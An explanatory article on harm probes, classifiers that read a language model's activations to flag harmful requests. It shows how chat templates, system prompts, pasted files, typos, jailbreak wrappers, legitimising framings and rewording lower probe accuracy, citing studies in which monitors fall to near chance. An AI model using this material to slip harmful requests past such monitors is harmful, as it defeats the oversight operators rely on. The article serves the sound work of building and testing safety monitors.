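# How chat templates, system prompts and pasted material change the scores of harm probes

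## What a harm probe reads and how surrounding text can change its score

A harm probe is a small classifier that scores how likely a request to a language model is to be harmful. Its input is the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes the request. A company that serves a model can run a probe on every request and block those that score high, or send them to a slower, more careful check. Researchers mostly train these probes on short requests with no other text around them. But requests to a deployed model arrive inside formatting markup, after instructions from the business that runs the service, and often beside documents, code or search results many times their length. Everything in the input other than the user's own request is *surrounding text*, and it can change a request's score even when the request's wording stays the same.

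Probes are appealing mainly because they add little computation. Using a second language model to judge every request can double the cost of serving if it is as capable as the first, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), whose findings informed probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) puts the overhead of screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku at about 25%. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, and the same paper gives an illustrative overhead of 0.1% for the simplest kind (the true figure depends on details Anthropic keeps confidential). In its tests on prompts seeking help with biological weapons, the better probes did about as well as a dedicated classifier a fiftieth the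 size of the main model, though nobody had yet attacked the probes directly. The defence in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also uses probes to score the model's output as it streams.

### From activations to a decision

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector for each token, called the *activation*. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harm probes on four open-weight base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, and Qwen2.5-14B, whose activations have 5,120. Each layer adds to what the earlier layers produced and draws in information from other tokens, so the activation at the last word of a request can reflect the whole request.

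A linear probe uses one layer and one *reading position*, the token or set of tokens whose activations it scores. Call the activation there x. The score is

s = w·x + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The dot product w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. To train the probe, a researcher collects requests with harmful and benign labels, records x for each, and fits w and b so that harmful requests score higher. Tsatsos did this with 450 prompts, and took as x the average activation over the last eight tokens of each. Averaging of this kind is one form of *pooling*, the combining of many tokens into a single score. Other forms take the highest-scoring token, or learn how much weight each token should get.

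The score becomes a decision once someone picks a threshold and flags every request that scores above it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign requests that are flagged, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Since nearly all traffic is benign, the FPR has to be low. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its probe catches 74.9% of harmful requests at an FPR of 1%. It flags 749 harmful requests and 9,990 benign ones, or about thirteen false alarms for every harmful request caught. A common metric is therefore *TPR at 1% FPR*, the share of harmful requests that score above a threshold that only 1% of benign requests exceed.

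The other usual measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random benign one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC needs no threshold, which is convenient but can hide failures. For example, in *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect malicious prompts, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and plainly harmful requests. They then introduced a few ordinary typing errors near the end of each test message, 3.3 character edits on average. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but TPR at 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, which means the share of attacks the probe missed rose more than fivefold.

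A few benign prompts can noticeably change TPR at 1% FPR. With 500 benign test requests, only five score above the threshold, so a couple of odd ones can shift the threshold and therefore the TPR. Cunningham and colleagues consider a single operating point too noisy for this reason. They average TPR over FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives a steadier number with a less direct meaning.

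### The same request, bare and deployed

In a curated dataset, a request such as "How do I get into a router when I don't have the password?" is the whole input. Tsatsos gave his probes prompts in this form, as raw text with no markup and not even the usual start-of-text marker.

Now suppose that an internet provider has built a support assistant on Llama 3.1, and a customer types the same sentence into it. The model receives a much longer text, in a format that Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation specifies. The text opens with a marker, and then a pair of markers around the word "system" introduces the *system prompt*, the instructions that the operator places before the conversation. In Meta's example, this block begins with two lines giving the model's knowledge cutoff date and today's date. The provider's own instructions follow, perhaps two pages on tone, refunds and supported devices.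 Next are an end-of-turn marker, a user header and the customer's sentence. Below the sentence, the customer has pasted the router's configuration file, 300 lines of settings. The assistant calls a search tool, and the software returns a page of the router's manual under a separate role that Llama 3.1 reserves for tool output. The sequence ends with an assistant header. These last tokens are the *generation-prompt tokens*, which prompt the model to begin its reply.

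The question about the router is now perhaps fifteen tokens out of several thousand, and the model receives them all as one sequence. The markup, or *chat template*, turns the conversation into that sequence. It differs even between closely related models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide shows two chat models, both fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, that wrap the same conversation in different markers.

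Many experiments give the model more surrounding text than the bare sentence has but less than the internet provider's assistant has. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran fifteen instruction-tuned models inside their own chat templates but with no system prompt. Good results in that setting are weak evidence of how a probe would behave after the provider's two-page system prompt.

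### What comes before the request and what comes after

In the models discussed here, surrounding text can affect the activations of a request's tokens only if it comes before them. Tokens exchange information through attention, which in these models is *causal*: at each layer, the model computes for every token a weighted mixture of information from that token and earlier ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model adds minus infinity to the raw attention score of every later token before turning the scores into weights, which makes the weight of each later token exactly zero. This happens at every layer, so later text cannot affect earlier tokens indirectly either.

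A system prompt can therefore change the activations on every token of the user's request, and so can the configuration file if the customer pastes it above the question. If the customer pastes the file below the question, the activations on the question's words stay the same.

Software for serving models relies on later text not changing the results computed for earlier text. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* documentation describes how a server stores the intermediate results for the opening of a text and reuses them for any later request with the same opening, without changing the model's output.

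The limits on what early tokens can represent also affect a model's behaviour. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compares multiple-choice prompts that put the background passage first with prompts that put it last, and reports a gap of 14.72 points between the two orders. When the passage comes last, the model encodes the answer options before it processes the passage. Repeating the options after the passage adds a second set of option tokens, which can encode information from the passage.

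Text after a request can still change the score, depending on where the probe reads. Mishra and colleagues point out that no activation can represent the whole request until the request's last token, and many probes read at that token or later. A probe at the end of the input reads an activation that can depend on the entire input, including any text after the request. The table applies this to the router example.

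| Surrounding text | Can it change the activations on the request's own tokens? | Can it change the activation on the input's last token? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's system prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Header that opens the user's turn | Yes | Yes |
| File pasted after the request | No | Yes |
| Tool result | No | Yes |
| Generation-prompt tokens | No | Yes |

Pooling is another way surrounding text can change the score. A probe that averages over every token in the input includes the configuration file's tokens, so the file changes the score even though the request's own activations are unchanged.

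### How a change in activations becomes a change in score

Suppose surrounding text changes the activation at the reading position from x to x + d. The new score is w·(x + d) + b, which equals the old score plus w·d, so only the part of d that lies along w changes the score.

A toy probe that takes three numbers instead of 4,096 has weights w = (2, −1, 0) and bias b = −1. An activation of x = (1, 0.5, 4) gets a score of 2 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5. If surrounding text adds d = (0, 0, 5) to the activation, the score stays at 0.5 because the third weight is zero. If the text instead adds d = (−0.5, 0, 0), a change one-tenth as large, the score drops by 1 to −0.5, and a probe with a threshold of zero no longer flags the request.

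The score can change by at most the length of w times the length of d, and it changes by that much only when the two vectors are parallel. David and colleagues use this bound to interpret the effects of typos. In all three models they tested, a single typo rotated the activation on the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, and the disturbance fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. So d is much larger for a probe that reads right beside the typo than for one that reads further along.

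A large shift in activations can leave a probe's performance almost unchanged. Tsatsos trained probes on several models and applied them unchanged to fine-tuned versions of those models. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35° in the fine-tuned models, yet AUC on his main test set changed by no more than 0.027 in either direction. His comparison varies the model and holds the text fixed, but the algebra is the same when the text varies, so damage to a probe has to be judged from its scores rather than from the size of the shift.

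Whether w has a component along d depends partly on the training data. If the harmful examples happened to share a layout feature, the fitted weights may respond to that feature (a *format confound*), and surrounding text that has it will then raise the score.

### Offset and loss of separation

The shift w·d can vary between requests, and how it varies determines whether the damage is easy to repair. An *offset* moves harmful and benign scores by the same amount, while a *loss of separation* makes the two groups of scores overlap more. Both can cause the same drop in the number of harmful requests caught.

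Suppose a probe's scores on bare requests are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for benign requests and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign requests and 74.9% of harmful ones. If the operator then deploys the probe with a chat template that lowers every score by 1, the harmful mean falls to 2 and the same threshold flags only 37.1% of harmful requests. Lowering the threshold to 1.33 restores both original rates.

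Suppose instead that the template lowers only the harmful scores, again to a mean of 2, and leaves the benign ones at a mean of 0. The TPR at the old threshold is again 37.1%. This time the threshold has to stay at 2.33 to keep flagging only 1% of benign requests. Lowering it to 1.33 would again catch 74.9% of harmful requests, but would also flag 9.2% of benign ones.

| Situation | Benign mean | Harmful mean | Threshold | FPR | TPR | AUC |
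|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare requests | 0 | 3 | 2.33 | 1% | 74.9% | 0.983 |
| Both means fall by 1 | −1 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.04% | 37.1% | 0.983 |
| Both means fall by 1, new threshold | −1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1% | 74.9% | 0.983 |
| Only the harmful mean falls by 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.33 | 1% | 37.1% | 0.921 |
| Only the harmful mean falls by 1, new threshold | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 9.2% | 74.9% | 0.921 |

The AUC column uses the formula AUC = Φ(D/√2), which Tsatsos derives for two bell curves of equal width. Here D is the distance between the means in standard deviations, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An offset doesn't change D, so it doesn't change the AUC.

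In this example, an experimenter who put only harmful requests behind the template would see the TPR fall to 37.1% but couldn't tell whether an offset or a loss of separation had caused it. Benign requests behind the same template would distinguish the two, because the offset lowers the FPR from 1% to 0.04% while the loss of separation leaves it at 1%. An experiment on surrounding text therefore needs both harmful and benign requests in the same surroundings.

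Separation can also fall when the average score stays the same. Suppose each request comes with different surrounding text, which shifts the scores by amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to whether the request is harmful. Both bell curves widen to a standard deviation of about 1.41, and at 1% FPR the probe now catches about 42% of harmful requests.

Pooling traffic from several formats can also reduce the share of harmful requests a probe catches. If half the requests arrive bare and half arrive in the template that lowers every score by 1, a single threshold set at 1% FPR overall catches about 82% of the harmful bare requests and 47% of the harmful templated ones, or 65% altogether. Because the template shifts every score by the same amount, an operator who knows each request's format can raise the total back to 74.9% by setting a separate threshold for each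 format.

Real measurements often mix the two effects. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of short contrasting prompts he had used for training. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, depending on the model, because those prompts scored lower overall. An offset alone could explain that drop. But the AUC was also lower, at 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench against 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, so a new threshold would have recovered only part of the loss. The two benchmarks contain different requests, so neither effect can be attributed to surrounding text.

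For the typing errors that David and colleagues studied, resetting the threshold did not restore the original performance. Malicious prompts fell below the threshold more readily than benign ones rose above it, so the probe separated the two less well at its operating point, even though the AUC was nearly unchanged.

Mishra and colleagues report a more severe case that does involve surrounding text. They tested Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a request's activation with the average activations of known harmful and known harmless requests. The test requests, half of them harmful, were wrapped in the elaborate fictional or procedural set-ups that people use to get round a model's refusals. The share of harmful prompts that Latent Guard let through plus the share of harmless ones it flagged came to between 0.78 and 0.96 in all fifteen models, where a coin flip would give 1. Moving the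 threshold would only trade one kind of error for the other. Every activation monitor in the study had an AUC of at least 0.998 on ordinary test prompts, but the published version of Latent Guard had a median AUC of 0.62 on the full set of reworded and wrapped prompts.

### When the score ought to change

So far, the surrounding text has not changed whether the request is harmful or benign, so any change in the score has counted as an error. Much surrounding text is like this. For example, switching to another model's chat template or changing the date in the system prompt doesn't make a question about getting into a router any more or less harmful. An offset in the score is still an error in these cases, but it is easy to fix.

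Other surrounding text can affect whether the request is harmful. Suppose the customer's message goes on to say that the router belongs to a neighbour who is away for the weekend. Most people would now judge the same fifteen tokens to be more harmful, so the probe's score should rise too.

Quoted material is the other common case. The same threat to burn down somebody's house is harmful if the user wants help making it more frightening, but benign if a forum moderator pastes it in and asks whether it breaks the rules. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on benign cybersecurity requests that resemble harmful ones, including requests to check code for vulnerabilities and to explain how a past breach worked.

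Stated purposes are harder to sort, because people lie about them. "I am a licensed penetration tester" may justify an answer or may be a pretext, and neither the probe nor the model can check, so researchers have to decide which it is when they label their data. Mishra and colleagues included 750 harmful requests wrapped in legitimising arguments and labelled all of them harmful. Measured against those labels, the framing lowered Latent Guard's AUC by between 0.10 and 0.37, depending on the model, and more training data did not remove the drop. A developer whose policy is to help people who give a plausible professional reason would relabel some of those prompts and count part of the drop as correct behaviour.

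David and colleagues offer a usable test for the easier cases. They count an edit as *intent-preserving* if a human reader would take both versions to express the same intent, whether or not the model's reply changes. In their check of 594 pairs of replies to clean and mistyped prompts, a judge model rated the intent as preserved in 94.6% of pairs, but the replies as substantively the same in only 76.6%. A researcher who used the model's reply as the standard would have counted many intent-preserving edits as changes of verdict.

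The same test works for surrounding text if a person labels the request together with everything around it. If the surrounding text changes but the label doesn't, any change in the score is error, and the next step is to measure how much of that error a new threshold can correct. The score should change when the label does, so a correction that kept it constant in those cases would make the probe worse.

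## Chat templates and the token at which the probe reads

A chat template can change a probe's score. Anyone who builds a single-position probe has to choose a token as well as a layer, and most of the convenient tokens are part of the template.

### The tokens around a request

The table follows the router question through Llama 3.1's template, leaving out the pasted file and the search tool.

| Tokens, in order | What their activations can reflect |
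|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | Only itself |
| System header, system prompt, end-of-turn marker | The system prompt up to that token |
| User header (opening marker, the word "user", closing marker, blank line) | The whole system prompt, but none of the request |
| The words of the request | The system prompt, and the request up to that word |
| End-of-turn marker, fifth from the end | The whole request, and the fact that it has ended |
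| Assistant header (opening marker, the word "assistant", closing marker, blank line) | All of the above, and the fact that a reply comes next |

A probe can't learn anything about the request from the markup before it, because causal attention prevents those tokens from carrying information about later text. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) excludes this markup from its analysis of safety behaviour for that reason. The remaining reading positions are the last word of the request, the end-of-turn marker and the four tokens of the assistant header, all of which can reflect the entire request.

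The last word differs between requests, so part of its activation encodes which word it is. The five markup tokens after it are the same for every request, so if a probe reads at the final blank line, any difference between two requests' activations there must come from the earlier text.

Papers name these positions inconsistently. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses "last user token" for the end-of-turn marker, whereas *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "last instruction token" for the last token of the user's own text. Counting back from the end is also unreliable across templates. Llama 2's template closes the user's turn with an instruction-end tag and adds no assistant header, so the fifth token from the end may belong to the request itself.

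### The end-of-turn marker against the final token

Fomin trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect malicious prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in emails, documents or tool output to hijack the model). Each probe was trained on 16 of 17 datasets and tested on the one left out (leave-one-dataset-out, or LODO). Fomin compared probes reading at the end-of-turn marker with probes reading at the last generation-prompt token, the blank line that ends the input. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the probes classified correctly at layer 31, the model's last.

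| Held-out dataset | Contents | End-of-turn marker | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8 | 65.0 |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8 | 97.7 |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly jailbreaks | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| LLMail | Emails with injected instructions | 71.4 | 29.1 |
| InjecAgent | Tool output with injected instructions | 98.9 | 94.9 |
| BIPIA | Mostly injections in emails, code and tables | 63.1 | 63.3 |
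| Enron | Benign emails | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| OpenOrca | Benign instructions | 98.0 | 96.5 |

The final token does better on 11 of the 17 datasets, but its average over all prompts is lower, at 78.9% against 81.8% for the end-of-turn marker. The lower average is due to LLMail, which makes up about a tenth of the 105,000 prompts and scores 42 points lower at the final token, enough to take four points off the average. An operator who chose the position with the higher average would get the worse one for direct harmful requests. At layer 27 the gap on LLMail is wider, with 84.0% at the end-of-turn marker and 24.1% at the final token.

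HarmBench and LLMail contain only malicious prompts, and Fomin kept the threshold fixed at 0.5, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the scores all shifted or the probe became worse at distinguishing malicious prompts from benign ones. The benign datasets provide a partial check. Their pooled false positive rate was 6.8% at the end-of-turn marker and about 6.2% at the final token, so moving to the final token did not lower scores in general. It may still have lowered the scores of all prompts laid out like an LLMail email, in which case a threshold set for that format would fix the problem. Testing benign emails in the same layout would show whether it did, but LLMail has none.

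Another of Fomin's comparisons avoids the threshold problem by using AUC. Its probes read layer-27 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a long list of mostly zero values. On datasets with both malicious and benign prompts, the probes had a mean AUC of 0.904 at the final token and 0.867 at the end-of-turn marker. Adding the same constant to every score in a dataset cannot change its AUC, so at least for these probes, position also affects how well the scores separate malicious from benign prompts.

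### Harm or the coming refusal

One possible reason for the split between harmful requests and injected emails is that the final token reflects whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues present evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal at different tokens.

In the first test, deleting the template tokens after the request made three chat models refuse fewer harmful requests from AdvBench. The refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The requests were identical with and without these tokens, so some of the computation behind a refusal must take place on them.

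Next they computed two average activations at each position, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, activations for these requests mostly lay closer to the average that matched their harmfulness. At the final template token, they lay closer to the average that matched the model's behaviour, though in Llama 2 this appeared only in the later layers.

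To test whether the two signals have different effects, the researchers ran a steering experiment, adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model ran. They took harmless instructions and appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", which the model would normally answer with no. Adding the harmfulness direction, taken from the last token of the request, tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction, taken from the final template token, did not change it.

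If the model refuses nearly all the harmful training examples and answers nearly all the benign ones, a harm probe at the final token can fit the labels by predicting refusal. It would then miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch.

The simplest kind of probe gets its harm direction by subtracting the average benign activation from the average harmful one. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that Arditi and colleagues used the same calculation, at the final template token, to find their "refusal direction" in 2024. Removing that direction from a model stops it refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse benign prompts.

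Leong and colleagues also locate safety decisions in the closing template tokens of six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama and Mistral families. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced some of its activations with those from a harmless request of the same length. This raised the probability of compliance more at the template tokens than at the request's own tokens.

But their results also suggest that these tokens carry more than a decision to refuse. Harmfulness probes trained on template positions could detect harmful content in the model's replies as it generated them. A refusal signal alone would not explain this, since a model that is producing harmful content has not refused.

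Fomin's results only partly fit the refusal account. A chat model usually refuses a HarmBench request but tends to follow or ignore an instruction hidden in an email, so a refusal signal would help a probe on HarmBench but not on LLMail. However, reading at the final token also worked better on WildJailbreak, whose prompts use role-play and similar devices to avoid refusal. Llama may have refused many of these prompts anyway, but Fomin did not record its replies.

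A probe that reads at the end of the template probably scores a mixture of harm and refusal, in proportions that depend on its training examples. A developer can check this by testing the probe on harmful requests that the model answers and benign requests that it refuses. Including both kinds in the training data should make the score depend more on harm and less on refusal.

Reading at the last token of the request avoids some of this problem, and the signal there seems to persist when refusal is removed. Llorente-Saguer compared ordinary chat models with "abliterated" versions, from which others had removed the refusal direction. Harm probes that pooled over the request's own tokens had AUCs within 0.003 of each other in the two versions. But reading at the last token of the request has its own weaknesses. Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built on the harmfulness signal, did badly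 on reworded and wrapped requests in Mishra and colleagues' tests.

### Reading a probe under a different template

A probe's weights fit one model's activations, so template mismatches arise within a single model or between its close relatives. The training script may have used raw text, or left out the generation-prompt tokens that the serving software adds. Someone may also fine-tune the model with new markup and keep the old probe.

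Tsatsos's probes average the last eight tokens of raw text. If someone ran one on a request in Llama 3.1's chat template without changing the code, it would average three tokens from the request and five of markup.

Part of the resulting change in activation is the same for every request, because the markup tokens are the same, and that part produces an offset. The rest depends on how the new position represents harm. Let m be the average harmful activation minus the average benign one at the new position. The gap between the two mean scores is then

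w·m = |w| |m| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the probe's weights and m. As θ approaches 90° the gap shrinks to nothing, and no threshold can restore it.

Llorente-Saguer measured how large this angle can get when only the reading method changes. On four chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, he fitted one direction at the final template token and another to the maximum of each activation dimension over the request's tokens. With the same text, template and layer, the two directions were 73° apart on average. The cosine of 73° is 0.29, so a probe fitted with one method and used with the other could lose about 70% of the gap between its mean scores.

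The probes separated the classes better than the angle suggests, because separation also depends on how widely scores spread within each class. The direction fitted to the maximum had a mean AUC of 0.990 when read at the maximum and 0.983 at the final template token. The direction fitted at the final token fell from 0.991 to 0.940 when he applied it to the maximum. That drop is serious, because if scores followed two bell curves of equal width, it would cut TPR at 1% FPR from about 85% to 45%.

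The same paper compares raw and templated text more directly. Llorente-Saguer fitted one probe on raw prompts and another on prompts in the model's own template, using the last token in both cases. The template helped in all four models. Mean AUC rose from 0.972 to 0.993, and mean TPR at 1% FPR rose from 69.3% to 90.8%, with gains of 14 to 30 points in individual models. But each probe read the format it was trained on, so the experiment shows that probes work well on templated text, not how much performance drops when the training and test formats differ. It also changes the kind of token the probe reads along with the format, because the last token is the end of the user's text in a raw prompt and a piece of markup in a templated one.

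These comparisons also show that small differences in AUC can hide large differences in TPR at a low FPR. Across 12 models, three ways of fitting a harm probe had mean AUCs of 0.982, 0.975 and 0.962, but mean TPRs at 1% FPR of 79.7%, 70.6% and 60.7%. The gaps were larger on Gemma-3-1B, where a direction fitted on the base model and applied to the chat version had an AUC of 0.922 and a TPR of 17.5%, compared with 0.979 and 75.1% for the chat version's own direction. That comparison changed the model rather than the text, but a template mismatch that lowered AUC by only 0.06 could reduce TPR by a similar amount.

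A brief search found no published test of a harm probe trained under one chat template and read under another. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a "cross-template" test for prompt-injection probes, but its templates appear to be wordings of the injected text, not chat markup. Testing a harm probe across chat templates would require only one model, one set of harmful and benign requests, and several templates, with the probe's weights held fixed.

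### Edits beside the reading position

Typos provide indirect evidence because researchers have measured what happens when the text right beside the reading position changes. David and colleagues found that a typo's effect on activations mostly fades within about ten tokens. They also measured the effect at the end-of-turn marker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where their single-position probe reads.

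The effect of an edit on the marker's activation depends heavily on its distance from the marker. Ten tokens before the marker, a mistyped letter turned the activation by 4.7° and a missing space turned it by 3.4°. One token before it, changing the final question mark to a full stop turned the activation by 7.9°, and changing it to a slash turned it by 26.4°, about three-quarters of the 34.6° average angle between two unrelated prompts. In short prompts, the effect has little distance over which to fade. When the researchers asked for the capital of "Crance", the marker's activation turned by 44.2°, although the model still answered Paris.

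A few errors near the end of each message had lowered the probe's TPR at 1% FPR by 12 points. The median malicious prompt's score barely changed, but one malicious prompt in twenty scored at least 0.49 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, so the errors did not shift all scores by the same amount.

A small neural network, though more powerful than the linear probe, did no better when reading the same end-of-turn marker. It lost 12.5 points of TPR, against 12.0 for the linear probe. Pooling over more tokens nearly removed the loss, provided the errors were near the end of the message. The table gives the change in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points. The right-hand column shows results for messages with a typo in every second word.

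| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, end-of-turn marker only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Neural network, mean over the user's turn | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Learned weights over the user's turn | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens in the user's turn | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging over the whole turn works well when a few tokens are disturbed but badly when half of them are, because a plain average weights damaged tokens as heavily as the rest. Using learned weights or the maximum score can reduce the damaged tokens' influence, and these methods held up best when errors were widespread. Reading after a fixed suffix and training on typos also helped, and later sections cover both.

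These figures measure the effect of typos, and a template change may affect scores differently. Typos differ from message to message, so their effect on the score varies, whereas new markup is the same in every message and should shift scores more consistently. But a template change can also replace the token at which the probe reads, so the effect has no distance over which to fade. The typo results show only that a probe reading at one token is sensitive to the text at or just before that token.

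For a pooled probe, the effect of markup should also depend on the length of the request. If the pool includes Llama 3.1's five closing tokens, they make up a quarter of it for the fifteen-token router question and about 1% for a 500-token message. A probe that takes a plain average could therefore pass a template test on long messages even if the template noticeably shifts its scores on short ones.

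## How probes learn format from curated training sets

A probe's training examples also affect how it responds to surrounding text. Researchers usually take harmful requests from one collection and benign requests from another. Fomin, for example, drew on AdvBench, where one entry tells the model to suggest ways of obtaining firearms illegally, and on Dolly, where one entry asks how hardwood differs from softwood. Besides differing in harm, these entries differ in sentence form, since one is a command and the other a question. If the two collections consistently differ in this way, sentence form predicts the label, as does any other consistent difference between them, such as length, punctuation or the usual opening words. Training puts weight on whatever separates the labelled examples, whether or not it relates to harm.

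### How much weight a format cue can take

A toy probe has two inputs. The first measures harm and averages 0 for benign requests and 2 for harmful ones. The second measures a feature of format and averages 0 for requests from the benign source and 4 for requests from the harmful source. The inputs vary independently around these averages, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe then weights each input by the difference between its two means divided by its variance, so harm gets a weight of 2 and format a weight of 4. Format gets the larger weight because it predicts the label better in this dataset.

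Scores then average 0 for benign requests and 2×2 + 4×4 = 20 for harmful ones, and each group has a standard deviation of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5. A threshold of 10 classifies 98.7% of each group correctly. The table shows the results for the same threshold when harmful and benign requests have the same format.

| Test requests | Benign mean | Harmful mean | Benign flagged | Harmful flagged | AUC |
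|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each class in its training format | 0 | 20 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.999 |
| All in the benign source's format | 0 | 4 | 1.3% | 9.0% | 0.736 |
| All in the harmful source's format | 16 | 20 | 91.0% | 98.7% | 0.736 |

A probe that used only the harm input would have an AUC of 0.921 in all three rows. Because of the confound, changing a request's format moves its score by 16, which a separate threshold for each format can correct. But the format input also varies among requests in the same format, and its large weight adds that variation to the score as noise. Even with the best threshold for the format, the probe in the lower two rows would classify only 67% of requests correctly.

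### What curated sets leave out

Requests in curated training sets usually have no system prompt, long pasted document, tool results or earlier turns. When neither the harmful nor the harmless examples include a system prompt, training does not constrain how the probe's score changes when one is added.

System prompts can distort a probe's scores more if only one class of training examples has them. Fomin describes three kinds of data in his benchmark that include a system prompt. Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password, puts the same system prompt before every attempt and is entirely malicious. BIPIA gives the model its task in a system prompt and is 95% malicious. InjecAgent, which also includes tool results, is entirely malicious. If the benign sources have no system prompts, a probe trained on this mixture can reduce its training error by treating a system prompt as a sign of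 attack. An operator who puts a system prompt before every request would then see higher scores on all of them.

Format can also affect probes for whether a model is being evaluated. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a standard probe of this kind misclassified more than 94% of deployment prompts in a benchmark-like format as evaluations.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) show that on several public safety datasets, a last-token probe on Qwen2.5-7B nearly reached its maximum performance after only 32 labelled examples. They note that in many public datasets, the label can be predicted from the words alone.

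Wu and Wei built harder datasets from *minimal pairs*, two examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label. In one pair, the harmful request is about which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one is about stage money. They also put both members of a pair inside the same jailbreak wrapper, email or tool output, so a probe can't predict the label from the surrounding text. Without such cues, probes need far more examples. On pairs of true and false statements, a probe that reads every layer and token needed about 8,200 labels on Qwen2.5-0.5B to get halfway from chance error to its best error, and about 240 on the 72-billion-parameter version.

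### Harmful phrasing with the harm removed

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether harm probes depend on phrasing. They used seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a simple classifier, that read the last token's activation at the last layer. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one benign dataset, with at most 500 examples from each.

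The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same two datasets, but they missed most harmful requests in other datasets. The table gives the percentage of requests classified correctly, as a range over the seven models. The benign training set was always Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

| Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
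|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

The researchers also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate within the same datasets, and mostly above 95%. Word counts are therefore enough to tell many of these datasets apart, so a probe's high accuracy on them is weak evidence that it has learned to recognise harm. This result doesn't show that the probes used the same cues as the naive Bayes classifiers, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Comparing them on the unseen datasets would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

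In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each request with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length the same, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models, probes trained on the original harmful requests classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned requests as benign, depending on the model and datasets, and flagged the rest as harmful.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, keeping their meaning but changing their instructional phrasing. The probes classified 82.7% to 100% of the paraphrases as benign. Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process.

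The cleaning result is strong evidence that phrasing affects the score, although some of the rewrites may be odd English, since the instructions to GPT-4o suggest turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". The paraphrase result is harder to interpret because the researchers did not report a control in which they paraphrased the original harmful requests in the same way. If the probes had called those benign too, it would mean that paraphrasing lowers every score, whereas if they had still flagged them, it would suggest that the probes can recognise harm when the phrasing isn't misleading.

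Changing the probe or the model did not help much. Probes at the first and middle layers caught 23% to 46% of AdvBench requests, about the same as at the last layer. Logistic regression and a small neural network trained on Gemma-3-4B did about as badly as the support vector machine on cleaned requests. Results were similar for base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and their chat versions.

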